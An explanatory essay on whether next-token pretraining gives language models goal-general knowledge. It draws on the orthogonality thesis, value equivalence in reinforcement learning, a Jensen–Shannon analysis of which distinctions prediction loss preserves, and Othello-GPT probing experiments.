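# Whether Next-Token Pretraining Gives Language Models Knowledge That Can Serve Any Goal

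## What it means for knowledge to serve any goal

A large language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers build these models in stages. In the first and longest, pretraining, they adjust the network's numerical weights until it predicts a vast body of existing text well. The finished model learned most of what it knows about chemistry, tax law or ordinary conversation at this stage. Later stages teach it to answer questions and carry out tasks. No one scores the model on a decision during pretraining, and one argument concludes from this that its knowledge is *goal-general*, meaning that it keeps the distinctions needed for many different goals, including goals that played no part in training. On this view, an agent that learned everything from reward would keep only what helped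 it earn that reward.

### The orthogonality thesis

The argument bears on an older claim about AI, that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) called this the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. Intelligence here means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, an artificial mind might have no aim except counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

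Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, so it does not imply that someone who knew how to build a superintelligent agent could easily give it a goal of their choosing.

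Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a weak and a strong form of the claim. In the weak form, a possible agent design exists for every computationally tractable goal. In the strong form, such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient, because pursuing the goal takes no more thought than achieving it requires. The entry asks readers to imagine aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips, so an agent that simply wanted paperclips should have none either. Neither form covers every way of building an agent. The entry gives the exception of AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can care only about functions of its sensory input, such as a reward signal. Nobody could easily modify it to care about diamonds in the outside world.

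Jessica Taylor points out that even if every combination of goal and intelligence is possible in principle, some may be far more natural than others.

### Factored agents and what they cost

In *orthogonality is expensive*, Beren Millidge distinguishes two senses of orthogonality. *Orthogonality in design* holds if someone could build an AI to optimise for any given goal. *Orthogonality at runtime* holds if a single AI, already working, can switch between arbitrary goals. Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence*, a defence of Bostrom's thesis aimed at philosophers, is mainly about design. Armstrong argues that agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist and that people could build them. He touches on runtime once, when he argues that an opponent of the thesis must also rule out general planners whose abilities someone could repurpose.

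The clearest case of runtime orthogonality is a fully factored agent, which has three separate parts. A *world model* (whatever inside a system lets it predict how the world, or a described situation, behaves) predicts the consequences of each candidate plan. A reward function ranks those consequences. A planner searches for the plan whose predicted consequences rank highest:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{o \sim M(\cdot \mid \pi)}\,[R(o)]$$

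Here M is the world model's distribution over outcomes o if the agent follows plan π, and R is the reward function. M does not depend on R, so an engineer could make a factored chess program lose on purpose by replacing only R.

Millidge argues that agents with limited computing power mostly give up this separation. Searching through plans at every step is slow, so designers train a network to output good actions directly (a policy) or to estimate how much reward will follow from each situation (a value function). Most of the planning then happens during training. But the reward function shapes every parameter of the trained network, and a policy that does well under one reward may do very badly under another.

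Designers can save more by dropping the separate world model too, as in the original deep Q-learning systems, which trained a single network end to end on reward. Such a network has to represent only what affects its reward, so it can ignore information that might be useful for another goal, and nobody can recover that information from the network afterwards. A fully flexible system would have to learn and store a great deal that its current goal never uses. Millidge therefore puts full orthogonality at one extreme of a trade-off between generality and efficiency, with humans and powerful deep learning systems somewhere short of it.

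Having a fixed policy limits an agent less than lacking the facts a new goal requires. An agent with a fixed policy could still make a new plan if it had a good world model, but if its network never kept the relevant facts, it would have to learn them first.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's post of *orthogonality is expensive* objected that Millidge had reversed the quantifiers. The familiar orthogonality thesis is that for every goal there is some possible AI that pursues it, and these AIs need have nothing in common, whereas Millidge's version requires one AI that could pursue every goal. Another commenter replied that the familiar thesis is then trivially true, and that arguments about AI risk usually rely on something stronger, such as a simple AI keeping a silly goal while its intelligence grows enormously.

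The objection is correct about what the orthogonality thesis means, as Bostrom's footnote concedes. Millidge's point about computing power still holds. Given the same amount of it, an agent that needs metallurgy for its goal will probably end up knowing more metallurgy than an agent that needs number theory. This isn't evidence against the thesis, but it does affect how hard the thesis would be to realise with the machines people build.

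### Where the training signal comes from

Language models are an odd case for Millidge's trade-off, because their developers pay for a great deal of general knowledge before anyone gives the model a particular task. In pretraining the signal comes from the text itself. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective, which training maximises, as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

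where θ stands for the weights, D for the collection of text, and x_t for the token at position t. With its sign reversed, this is the cross-entropy loss. At each position the model gives some probability to the token that in fact came next, and the loss is large where that probability was small. A token in a recipe counts for as much as a token in a proof. The product is a *base model*, which continues text fluently but has had no training as an assistant.

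*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents one such pipeline in unusual detail. The team pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens, and reports that this stage gave the model most of its knowledge and used most of the computation. The team then trained the model under the same objective on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected text, a stage it calls mid-training. It chose its mix of sources by forecasting benchmark scores, included about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in the pretraining data, and added records of AI agents at work during mid-training. The training text therefore reflected the developers' aims and was not a neutral sample of human writing, although the loss was calculated in the same way for every token.

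*Post-training* usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect example responses to instructions and train the model to predict those responses. The model still learns from text, but from text chosen to show the desired behaviour. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), SFT mostly elicits and formats abilities that the base model already has.

Reinforcement learning replaces the target text with a score, called the reward. The model generates its own responses, which makes the training *on-policy*, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the expected reward of those responses. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three steps. Developers collect human judgements about which responses are better, train a separate network, the reward model, to predict such judgements, and then train the language model to produce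 responses that the reward model scores highly. In the last step, they limit each update so that the model does not lose its command of language. Developers often also penalise the KL divergence between the new model and the old, which measures how far one model's probability distribution is from the other's.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps this objective but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the result. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the term, applied the method to mathematics problems and to instructions that a program can confirm were followed. The run was small, with about 10,000 prompts according to Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Pipelines have grown since then. Lambert describes leading models by 2026 as going through many rounds of post-training, and the K2 Team trained five separate reinforcement-learning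 experts for its largest model, in areas such as search and tool use, then merged their weights into one model.

Accounts of training tend to attribute a model's knowledge to pretraining and its behaviour to later stages. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on post-training, calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source", because it cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes. Yet the book also says that reinforcement learning teaches models to judge when to search again and when to stop, and that no earlier stage can teach this. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also finds that capability gains come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after initial training, such as giving models more computing power while they answer. The sculptor comparison therefore seems too simple for skills, though it may hold better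 for facts.

### The argument in premises

With the stages in view, the case for goal-general knowledge runs roughly as follows.

1. A language model gets most of its knowledge from next-token prediction, on text about a very wide range of subjects by people with a very wide range of aims.
2. To predict such text well, a model must keep the distinctions that change what text comes next, whether or not they matter to any one goal.
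3. For almost any goal that someone might give the system, the distinctions needed to pursue it are among those that change what text comes next.
4. An agent trained only on reward needs to keep only the distinctions that affect its reward.
5. Post-training redirects the pretrained knowledge and leaves most of it in place.

A finished language model has knowledge that could serve almost any goal, while an agent trained from scratch on a narrow reward may not have such knowledge.

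Premise 2 describes only a pressure, because no training run reaches the lowest possible loss and a network of limited size has to leave something out. It most likely leaves out the distinctions that rarely affect a prediction.

Premise 3 links text to goals. Two states of the world are *training-equivalent* if they give the same next-token probabilities in every context in the training text. If one of two identical valves in a factory is faulty and nothing in the text indicates which, pretraining doesn't help an agent whose goal is to close the faulty one. A reader of Millidge's essay suggested the narrower conclusion that pretrained models are good at pursuing any goal that is plausible under the training distribution. That would still include most goals that people have. The reader guessed that some of this flexibility survives reinforcement learning.

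Premise 4 concerns only what reward training permits. Reinforcement learning researchers have defined this precisely using value equivalence, under which two models are interchangeable if they give the same value updates for a chosen set of policies and value functions. An agent may still keep more than it has to, and one rewarded on thousands of unrelated tasks might need to keep nearly everything. Experiments find that post-training changes models, so premise 5 depends on what changes and by how much.

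### Encoded, usable, and without a goal

Even if the argument were sound, its conclusion would be ambiguous, because "goal-general" can refer to three different properties. The most modest is that the model *encodes* the needed distinctions, so that its internal state differs when the relevant fact differs. The premises bear most directly on this property. The second is that the model can *use* what it encodes for a new goal, which encoding alone does not guarantee. *What Broke & Why* describes a base model as one that "knows a great deal and can do almost nothing with it on command", so it encodes knowledge that it cannot readily use. Some writers mean a third property, that the system *has no goal* of its own.

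The idea that a base model has no goal owes much to "Simulators", a September 2022 essay by a writer called Janus. Janus calls any model trained with predictive loss a simulator and compares it to a law of physics. The same law can govern agents with different values, depending on the starting conditions, and in a language model the prompt sets those conditions. In Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators*, Scott Alexander considers whether "complete this text" might count as the model's goal, but finds that a stretch, like calling physics an agent whose goal is to make things happen according to physical law.

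The forum writer porby calls this property *goal agnosticism* and defines it by two conditions in an *FAQ*. First, a random sample of the system's behaviour must have only a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimiser with incorrigible preferences about the outside world. Second, the system must have no unconditional preferences about the outside world, meaning that the utility function that best describes it covers only how inputs map to outputs. The first condition excludes cases such as a machine with a switch that runs either a bot that does nothing or a bot that seeks the worst possible outcomes. The machine as a whole has no preferences until someone sets the switch, but half of its settings are catastrophic. porby likens a language model's prompt to a switch with an astronomical number of positions, hardly any of which produce a catastrophic agent.

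porby also has an argument for why prediction should produce this property. Take a model that trains on games of ordinary chess and of antichess, in which players try to lose their pieces. If a preference for losing pieces leaks into the model's predictions of ordinary chess, those predictions get worse and training weakens the preference there. In antichess games the same preference improves the predictions, so it survives in that context only. With millions of different writers and programs in the data, almost no preference is common to all of them, and porby expects none to survive unconditionally. The reasoning is plausible for broad text prediction, but it covers the predictor and not the characters that the predictor plays. porby accepts that a goal-agnostic model could play chess to win, and that a strong one conditioned to produce only disastrous sequences would produce disaster.

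Goal agnosticism is different from having knowledge that can serve any goal. When asked whether the term means an optimiser whose goal can change arbitrarily, porby answers "Nope!" Millidge's factored agent is such an optimiser. Given a paperclip reward, it has a goal, even though its world model could serve many others. A bot that does nothing has no goal, and it needs no knowledge of the world.

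## What each training loss forces a model to keep

A loss requires a distinction if a model must keep it to reach the lowest possible loss. Theorists have worked out what reward-based training and next-token prediction each require, which makes premises 4 and 2 of the argument precise. Their theorems describe the best models under each loss, but not how training finds them.

A small example can illustrate both losses. A room has a door that is locked or unlocked and walls that are red or blue, so it has four possible states. An agent earns a reward for getting through the door, whatever the colour of the walls.

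### Value equivalence

Reinforcement learning theory usually describes an environment as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability p(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and an expected reward r(s,a). A model of the environment is an estimate of these probabilities and rewards. The value function of a policy π gives the total reward that an agent can expect from each state if it follows π, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1. To calculate it, an algorithm can start from any function v that assigns a number to each state, and apply the Bellman update again and again:

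$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s),\ s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s,a)}\,[\,r(s,a) + \gamma v(s')\,]$$

Each update replaces a state's estimated value with the expected sum of the next reward and the discounted estimate for the next state. With repeated updates, the estimates converge to the value function of the policy π, whatever their starting values.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare models by these updates alone. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if

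$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } v \in V$$

where the plain operator uses one model and the operator with a tilde uses the other. An agent that plans only with these policies and functions gets the same results from both models, so it loses nothing by using whichever is easier to learn.

Suppose the agent in the room can either turn a key, which unlocks the door, or push the door. Pushing an unlocked door earns a reward of 1, and the door then locks again. The walls never change colour. Let γ be 0.9, and let v be 1 in unlocked states and 0 in locked ones. If the agent turns the key in a locked red room, the update gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

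Now suppose a faulty model predicts the lock correctly but has the walls change to a random colour at every step. Turning the key leads to an unlocked red room or an unlocked blue room with equal probability. Since v is 1 in both, the update is still 0.9. The two models give the same update for every policy, every state and every function that depends only on the lock. A learner trained only on these updates can therefore discard the colour of the walls without increasing its loss.

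The two models are no longer value equivalent once we add one more function, u, which is 1 in red rooms and 0 in blue ones. When the agent turns the key in a locked red room, the true model gives an update of 0.9, while the faulty model gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can shrink the class of models that are value equivalent to the true one, but never enlarge it. With all policies and all functions, only the true model remains, or none if the learner's family of models doesn't include it.

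The collapse doesn't take infinitely many checks, because a model that gives correct updates for two functions also gives correct updates for any weighted sum of them. Policies combine in a similar way, state by state. If the rewards are known, the transition probabilities of the value-equivalent models occupy a space with at most

$$|S|\,\big(|S||A| - mk\big)$$

dimensions. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, m is the number of independent policies, and k is the number of independent functions. A model of the room, with four states and two actions, has 24 free transition probabilities. With two independent policies, the bound is 24 for one function, 16 for two, 8 for three and 0 for four.

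Premise 4 therefore depends on how varied the reward training is. Training on a single reward gives the agent only the functions that arise while it learns to earn that reward. Training on many unrelated rewards would give it more functions, which is consistent with a separate theorem that sufficiently general agents must contain world models.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) sets a looser condition, which makes it easier for a model to forget things. The model only has to give the right final value function for each policy, not the right intermediate updates. Even when this must hold for every policy, many different models can meet the condition, and an optimal policy for any of them is also optimal in the real environment. If none of the value functions depend on some feature, such as the background of an image, a model can get that feature's behaviour completely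 wrong and still meet the condition.

Whether a feature matters in this way depends on the policies as well as the reward. Suppose a policy turns the key only in red rooms and always pushes the door in blue ones. In a locked blue room, it never earns a reward because the walls stay blue. Under the faulty model, the walls eventually turn red, so the policy has a positive value in that room. An agent evaluating this policy needs to know how wall colour behaves, even though colour doesn't directly affect reward.

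### Training on values instead of observations

The usual way to learn a model of an environment is maximum likelihood, which fits the probabilities of all the transitions in the data. A *decision-aware loss* instead scores the model by the values or decisions computed from it. One version adds up the errors in the Bellman updates:

$$\ell_{\Pi,V} = \sum_{\pi \in \Pi}\ \sum_{v \in V} \left\lVert \mathcal{T}_\pi v - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \right\rVert$$

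When a model is too small to represent everything, maximum likelihood and decision-aware losses can lead to very different results. Grimm and colleagues prove this with a simple construction. For example, suppose an environment has three places, and the model stores only the probability of staying in each place and splits the remaining probability equally between the other two. From the second place, the true probabilities are 10% for moving to the first, 20% for staying and 70% for moving to the third. Maximum likelihood sets the probability of staying to 20%, so the model predicts a 40% chance of moving to the first place. If only the first place affects value, a decision-aware loss instead sets the probability of staying to 80%. The model then predicts the correct 10% for the first place but is badly wrong about the other two.

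Their experiments compared the two losses on small benchmark tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. Agents generally earned more reward when they planned with decision-aware models than with maximum-likelihood models, especially when the models had little capacity. This supports Millidge's point that learning general knowledge can make a model worse at a particular task.

The best-known system of this kind is DeepMind's MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019). MuZero was trained without the rules of any game. It turns an observation into a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates for each move it considers. From each hidden state it predicts the immediate reward, the value and the best policy. Training penalises only errors in these three predictions and large weights, so the hidden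 state does not have to contain enough information to reconstruct the board or the screen. MuZero still matched the superhuman play of AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi.

Decision-aware losses can even favour models that are wrong about things that affect reward. Suppose the key works only 70% of the time, and the value of the next state is 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. A common form of the loss is the squared difference between the value of one outcome drawn from the model and the value of one real outcome. The average loss is 0.42 for a model with the correct 70% probability, but only 0.30 for a model in which the key always works. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that losses of this family have this flaw when the model is random, because they also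 penalise variation in the model's own predictions.

A deterministic model can avoid the problem if it can predict a made-up intermediate state with a value of 0.7. Its average loss is then 0.21 and its value is right, but it no longer represents that the key sometimes fails. Voelcker and colleagues show that a deterministic model is enough to predict values one step ahead, even in a random environment. Their proposed correction for random models improved performance in some environments.

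In practice, learned models fall short even of value equivalence. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two simple control tasks and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They used the learned models to predict the rewards of different policies. The predictions were less accurate for policies that differed more from the one that had collected the training data, which limited how much an agent could improve by planning. The reward was the same throughout, and the errors came from limited experience of other policies.

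Researchers can also add a loss to MuZero that trains the network to predict future observations. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that this made the learned model more faithful to the environment, though planning still played much the same role. The original losses had evidently left out some information about the environment that the agent could have learned. Neither set of experiments shows that a network trained on reward keeps only what it needs.

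### Entropy and the cost of a shared prediction

Next-token prediction uses no reward at all. Working out what it requires takes a few definitions from information theory. The *entropy* of a probability distribution P over possible next tokens y measures how uncertain the next token is, in bits:

$$H(P) = -\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit. If one has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, the entropy is about 0.469 bits, because the next token is easier to guess.

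When the true distribution is P and a model predicts Q, the average loss is the entropy of P plus the KL divergence from P to Q:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log_2\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero if Q equals P and positive otherwise. It is the extra loss from predicting Q, on top of the loss that uncertainty would cause even with a perfect prediction.

*Jensen–Shannon divergence* extends this to a model that has to make the same prediction in several different situations. Suppose situation i has a true distribution Pᵢ and a weight αᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. Let P̄ be the weighted average of these distributions. Then

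$$\mathrm{JS}_\alpha(P_1,\ldots,P_n) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_i\,\|\,\bar P)$$

This is the average extra loss from predicting P̄ in every situation. It is zero only if all the situations with positive weight have the same distribution.

For example, suppose two situations are equally common and only two tokens are possible. The first token has probability 0.9 in one situation and 0.1 in the other. The average prediction gives each token a probability of 0.5. Its extra loss in either situation is 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.531 bits, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is also about 0.531 bits.

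### How the next-token loss divides

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, uses these quantities to work out which facts about the world a predictor has to keep. The analysis assumes a finite set of world states, each with a prior probability. In state w, the next token after a context c has the distribution P_w(·|c), and the training text determines how often each context occurs. An *encoding* assigns each state a code, and it merges two states if it gives them the same code. A predictor that sees only the code and the context has to make the same prediction for merged states in the same context.

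For any encoding, the lowest possible loss follows in a few steps. Take a group of merged states x and a single context. If the predictor outputs the distribution q, its loss in state w is the entropy of P_w plus the KL divergence from P_w to q. Only the divergence depends on q. Averaged over the group, with each state weighted by its share α of the group's prior probability, the divergence splits into two parts:

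$$\sum_{w \in x}\alpha_w D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_w\,\|\,q) = \mathrm{JS}_\alpha\big(\{P_w\}_{w \in x}\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar P_x\,\|\,q)$$

The best prediction q is the group's average distribution, P̄_x, because it makes the last term zero. The Jensen–Shannon term remains because no single prediction can match several different distributions.

Averaging over all groups and contexts gives the lowest loss for an encoding p:

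$$L^*(p) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w,c}\big[H(P_w(\cdot \mid c))\big]}_{\text{irreducible entropy}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\sum_x \pi_x\, \mathrm{JS}_{\alpha_x}\big(\{P_w(\cdot \mid c)\}_{w \in x}\big)\Big]}_{\text{Jensen–Shannon excess}}$$

where π_x is the total prior probability of group x. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain for a reader who knew the context and the exact state of the world, and no encoding can reduce it. The second is the cost of merging states. It is zero exactly when every group contains only training-equivalent states, which no training context can tell apart.

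Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, reaches a matching result starting from earlier text instead of states of the world. If a model's internal summary is the same for two histories with different next-token probabilities, no later layer can separate them, so the model makes the same prediction for both. The extra loss is again an average KL divergence between the correct predictions and the shared one. The model can discard information without increasing the loss only if that information never changes the next-token probabilities.

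These results make premise 2 precise for the best possible predictor. How much a distinction matters depends on how many contexts it affects and how strongly it changes the next token.

### The room under the next-token loss

Suppose 1% of the contexts in a body of text depend on the colour of the room, such as "The walls were painted", and that red and blue rooms are equally common. In a red room, the next token is "red" with probability 0.9 and "blue" with probability 0.1. In a blue room, these probabilities are reversed. A model that doesn't distinguish red rooms from blue ones can do no better than give each word a probability of 0.5, so its average loss in these contexts is 0.531 bits higher than that of a model that predicts the correct probabilities for each room. This raises its average loss over the whole text by about 0.0053 bits per token.

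If only one context in a million depends on the colour, merging red and blue rooms raises the minimum average loss by about 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ bits per token. If the text never depends on the colour, merging them does not raise the minimum loss at all.

Next-token loss weights the lock only by its effect on the text. If the lock affects a tenth as many contexts as colour does, with the same probabilities, merging locked and unlocked rooms raises the loss by only a tenth as much as merging rooms of different colours. This is true even though the lock determines whether the agent can get its reward. An agent whose training involves only the lock can discard the colour, but the best next-token predictor has to keep both as long as both affect the text.

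Ignoring a rare distinction adds little to the loss at any one training step, but the total can be large. If one context in a million depended on colour, the pretraining text of the largest K2-Horizon model would contain about 15 million such contexts, and merging the colours would add about 8 million bits to the loss summed over the whole run.

Adding new kinds of text can make a predictor separate states that it could previously merge, but Dalla Riva proves that it cannot make a necessary distinction unnecessary. Similarly, adding functions can only shrink a class of value-equivalent models. With enough policies and functions, value equivalence requires the true model of the environment, but even with enough text, prediction requires only the distinctions that could affect text. If two states would give the same next-token probabilities after every context, no amount of text can separate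 them, although an agent with cameras or other sensors might.

Next-token prediction therefore gives a model general knowledge only within what its training text covers, which is why pretraining could not help an agent find the faulty valve in the earlier example.

### The simplest optimal encoding and where it fails

The theorem allows a model to keep more than it needs. If text never mentions the colour of the walls, an encoding that tracks both the lock and the colour predicts just as well as one that tracks only the lock. Dalla Riva measures an encoding's complexity by the entropy of its codes. If all four states of the room are equally likely, tracking both facts takes 2 bits, compared with 1 bit for the lock alone.

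In general, the simplest encoding with no excess loss has one code for each class of training-equivalent states. Using the same code for two classes would cause excess loss, and splitting a class would add complexity without improving the predictions. The same idea appears in *Computational Mechanics*, a 1999 working paper from the Santa Fe Institute, which proves that the simplest accurate predictor groups past observations into "causal states". *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) defines a causal state as the set of all pasts that lead to the same prediction.

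If training favours simpler encodings, a model may lose some distinctions even though they improve its predictions slightly. Dalla Riva represents this pressure by adding a complexity penalty to the loss:

$$J_\beta(p) = L^*(p) + \beta\, H(p(W))$$

Here H(p(W)) is the entropy of the codes, and β is the number of bits of prediction loss that count as much as one bit of complexity. Separating two merged groups is worthwhile when the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between their predictions is more than β times the entropy of the split. The split between red and blue has an entropy of 1 bit because the colours are equally common. If 1% of contexts depend on colour, the model should keep colour only if β is below about 0.0053. If one context in a million does, β has to be below 5.3 × 10⁻⁷.

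Dalla Riva checked this rule on translations of Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto*, treating each language as a state of the world. As β increased, exact calculations matched the rule's predictions at every step for the *Commedia* and departed from them once for the *Manifesto*. These calculations test the mathematics of the penalty, but they don't show that ordinary training minimises it, and Dalla Riva doesn't claim that it does.

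If real training has a similar tendency, it could remove knowledge that is very important for some goals. Dalla Riva suggests that whether a proof is valid, whether code is correct, or whether a long argument is consistent often has only a small effect on the next token. An agent would need these distinctions to prove theorems or write reliable software, but next-token loss might do little to make a model keep them.

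A model can also fail when people use it in contexts that depend on distinctions missing from its training text. Suppose the next token in the training text never depended on wall colour, so the simplest optimal encoding merged red and blue rooms. If 10% of later contexts do depend on colour, with the same 0.9 and 0.1 probabilities, the model's excess loss is at least 0.053 bits per token. Training loss can't reveal this problem. Training favoured no particular answer about colour, so two models can both reach the lowest possible training loss and still give different answers.

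A prompt cannot recover a distinction that never affects the model's output, as long as the model's weights stay fixed. A user can still state in the prompt that the walls are red, and a model that understands the words can use this. The missing knowledge matters when the model has to supply the fact itself.

Dalla Riva also tested very small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on code in the programming language Lisp. The score measured how much better the models predicted code with correctly balanced brackets than the same code with its brackets scrambled. Models trained on code without brackets scored −0.002, essentially no difference, which is unsurprising because they had never seen brackets. The score rose to 0.46 when 10% of the training code had brackets and to 0.78 when all of it did. The models trained on code with brackets learned to recognise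 balanced code without labels marking which examples were balanced.

### From the optimum to a trained network

Language models learn by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the weights to reduce the loss on successive batches of text. Dalla Riva states that the decomposition is a theorem about the optimum, not about the weights that gradient descent reaches.

Dalla Riva gives a guarantee for limited data, but it is very conservative. It applies to an idealised learner that chooses among a fixed set of encodings and always makes the best predictions each encoding allows. Suppose the only choice is whether to merge the two wall colours, and no possible token has a probability below 0.1. For 95% confidence that the learner will keep the colours separate, the formula requires about 3.4 million tokens if 1% of contexts depend on colour, and about 340 trillion if one context in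 a million does.

The second figure is far higher than such a learner would usually need. Each relevant context gives on average about 0.531 bits of evidence that the colours differ, so 20 contexts, which would appear in roughly 20 million tokens, give more than 10 bits. Neither estimate applies directly to gradient descent, which has to learn the distinction at the same time as everything else.

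The setup is also simpler than real language modelling. Dalla Riva draws the state of the world and the context independently, and gives the predictor a code for the state. A language model has to work out the state from the text, where the same sentence may both reveal a fact and depend on it. To apply the theory to a trained network, Dalla Riva treats two states as merged if the network produces the same outputs for both in essentially all training contexts. The theorem therefore concerns differences in behaviour, and experiments on trained networks are needed to find where and in what form they store the information.

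A good next-token predictor may not have a compact picture of its situation. Suppose a novel mentions red walls in its first chapter and doesn't return to them until the last. In between, the colour may have no effect on the next token. A transformer can look back at earlier text using a mechanism called attention, so it can retrieve the colour when it becomes relevant and doesn't have to carry it along at every step.

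A *belief state* is a summary of the past that contains everything needed to predict the whole future. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out that next-token training alone does not guarantee one. Their method also trains the network to predict its own next hidden state from the current state and the next token, and they prove that meeting both objectives perfectly produces belief states. Hong also distinguishes information sufficient to predict the next token from information sufficient to predict the whole future. An agent that plans by imagining several steps ahead could use a belief state directly, but knowledge spread across earlier text may be harder to use this way.

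A model may also keep a distinction but fail to use it. To account for this, Dalla Riva adds a third part to the loss, besides the irreducible entropy and the loss from merging states. This *decoding gap* is the extra loss when the model cannot make the best possible predictions from what it has encoded, for instance because it has too little computation when it answers. Writing out intermediate steps can reduce the gap without changing the weights. How large the gap is in real transformers is an open problem.

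## What next-token predictors turn out to represent

To test what a trained next-token predictor represents, researchers need to know the full state of the world its data describes. They don't know this for ordinary text, so many experiments use board games, simulated planets or geometry problems. The networks in these experiments are trained like language models, to predict the next token in a sequence, and researchers can compare the networks' representations with the true state.

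### Othello-GPT

The best-known of these experiments uses Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs of their own colour on an eight-by-eight board. Any opposing discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs then change colour. A single move can affect squares some distance away, so working out the state of the board from a list of moves takes some effort.

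Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small version of GPT on lists of Othello moves. Each token named the square of one move, and nothing in the data described the board or the rules. The researchers chose Othello because it is simpler than chess but still has too many possible games for a network to memorise. A program generated the main model's training games by picking legal moves at random, so the model could learn which moves were legal but not which were good.

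After training, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with about 93% before. The researchers also trained a model without the games that began on one particular square, about a quarter of the total. According to the forum post *Large language models learn to represent the world*, this model's moves were legal 99.98% of the time, even though the test included positions from those games.

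To see whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues used *probes*. A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's internal activations as input and tries to predict some fact about the situation, in this case whether a square is black, white or empty. The network's own weights stay fixed. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

$$p(\text{black, white or empty} \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h)$$

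Here h is the list of activations, W is the probe's learned matrix, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. Linear probes got about 25% of squares wrong, barely better than the same probes on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer cut the error to about 5%, and the extra layer gave no such benefit on an untrained network.

The linear probes had failed because of how the researchers labelled the squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. Black and white take turns, so a linear probe for "black" finds a signal that reverses with every move. With the labels "mine" and "theirs", linear probes recovered the board well.

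### What a probe can establish

A probe with enough capacity might extract the list of moves from the activations and work out the board itself. The comparison with an untrained network guards against this. Information about the moves also passes through that network, so a probe that could work out the board itself should have succeeded there too.

Information can also be present in a network without affecting its output. Li and colleagues tested whether the network used its board information by changing the activations until their probe decoded a different board. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, as Adam Karvonen recounts in *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*. This is much stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy alone, since it means the network's predictions depend on what the probe detects.

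A probe still finds only what a researcher thinks to look for. Researchers may be able to recover several descriptions of a situation from the same activations, and a probe's accuracy doesn't show which of them the network relies on. It also shows little about how the network would use its knowledge on a new task.

The basic finding extends beyond one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They conclude that all seven learned the layout of the board and learned very similar features.

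### Strong play and the amount of data

Li and colleagues also trained a network on games from Othello championships. Probes misclassified about 12% of squares for this network, compared with about 5% for the network trained on random games. About 5% of the championship network's predicted moves were illegal. The difference in probe error led to a forum dispute about whether learning to play well makes a model stop representing the board.

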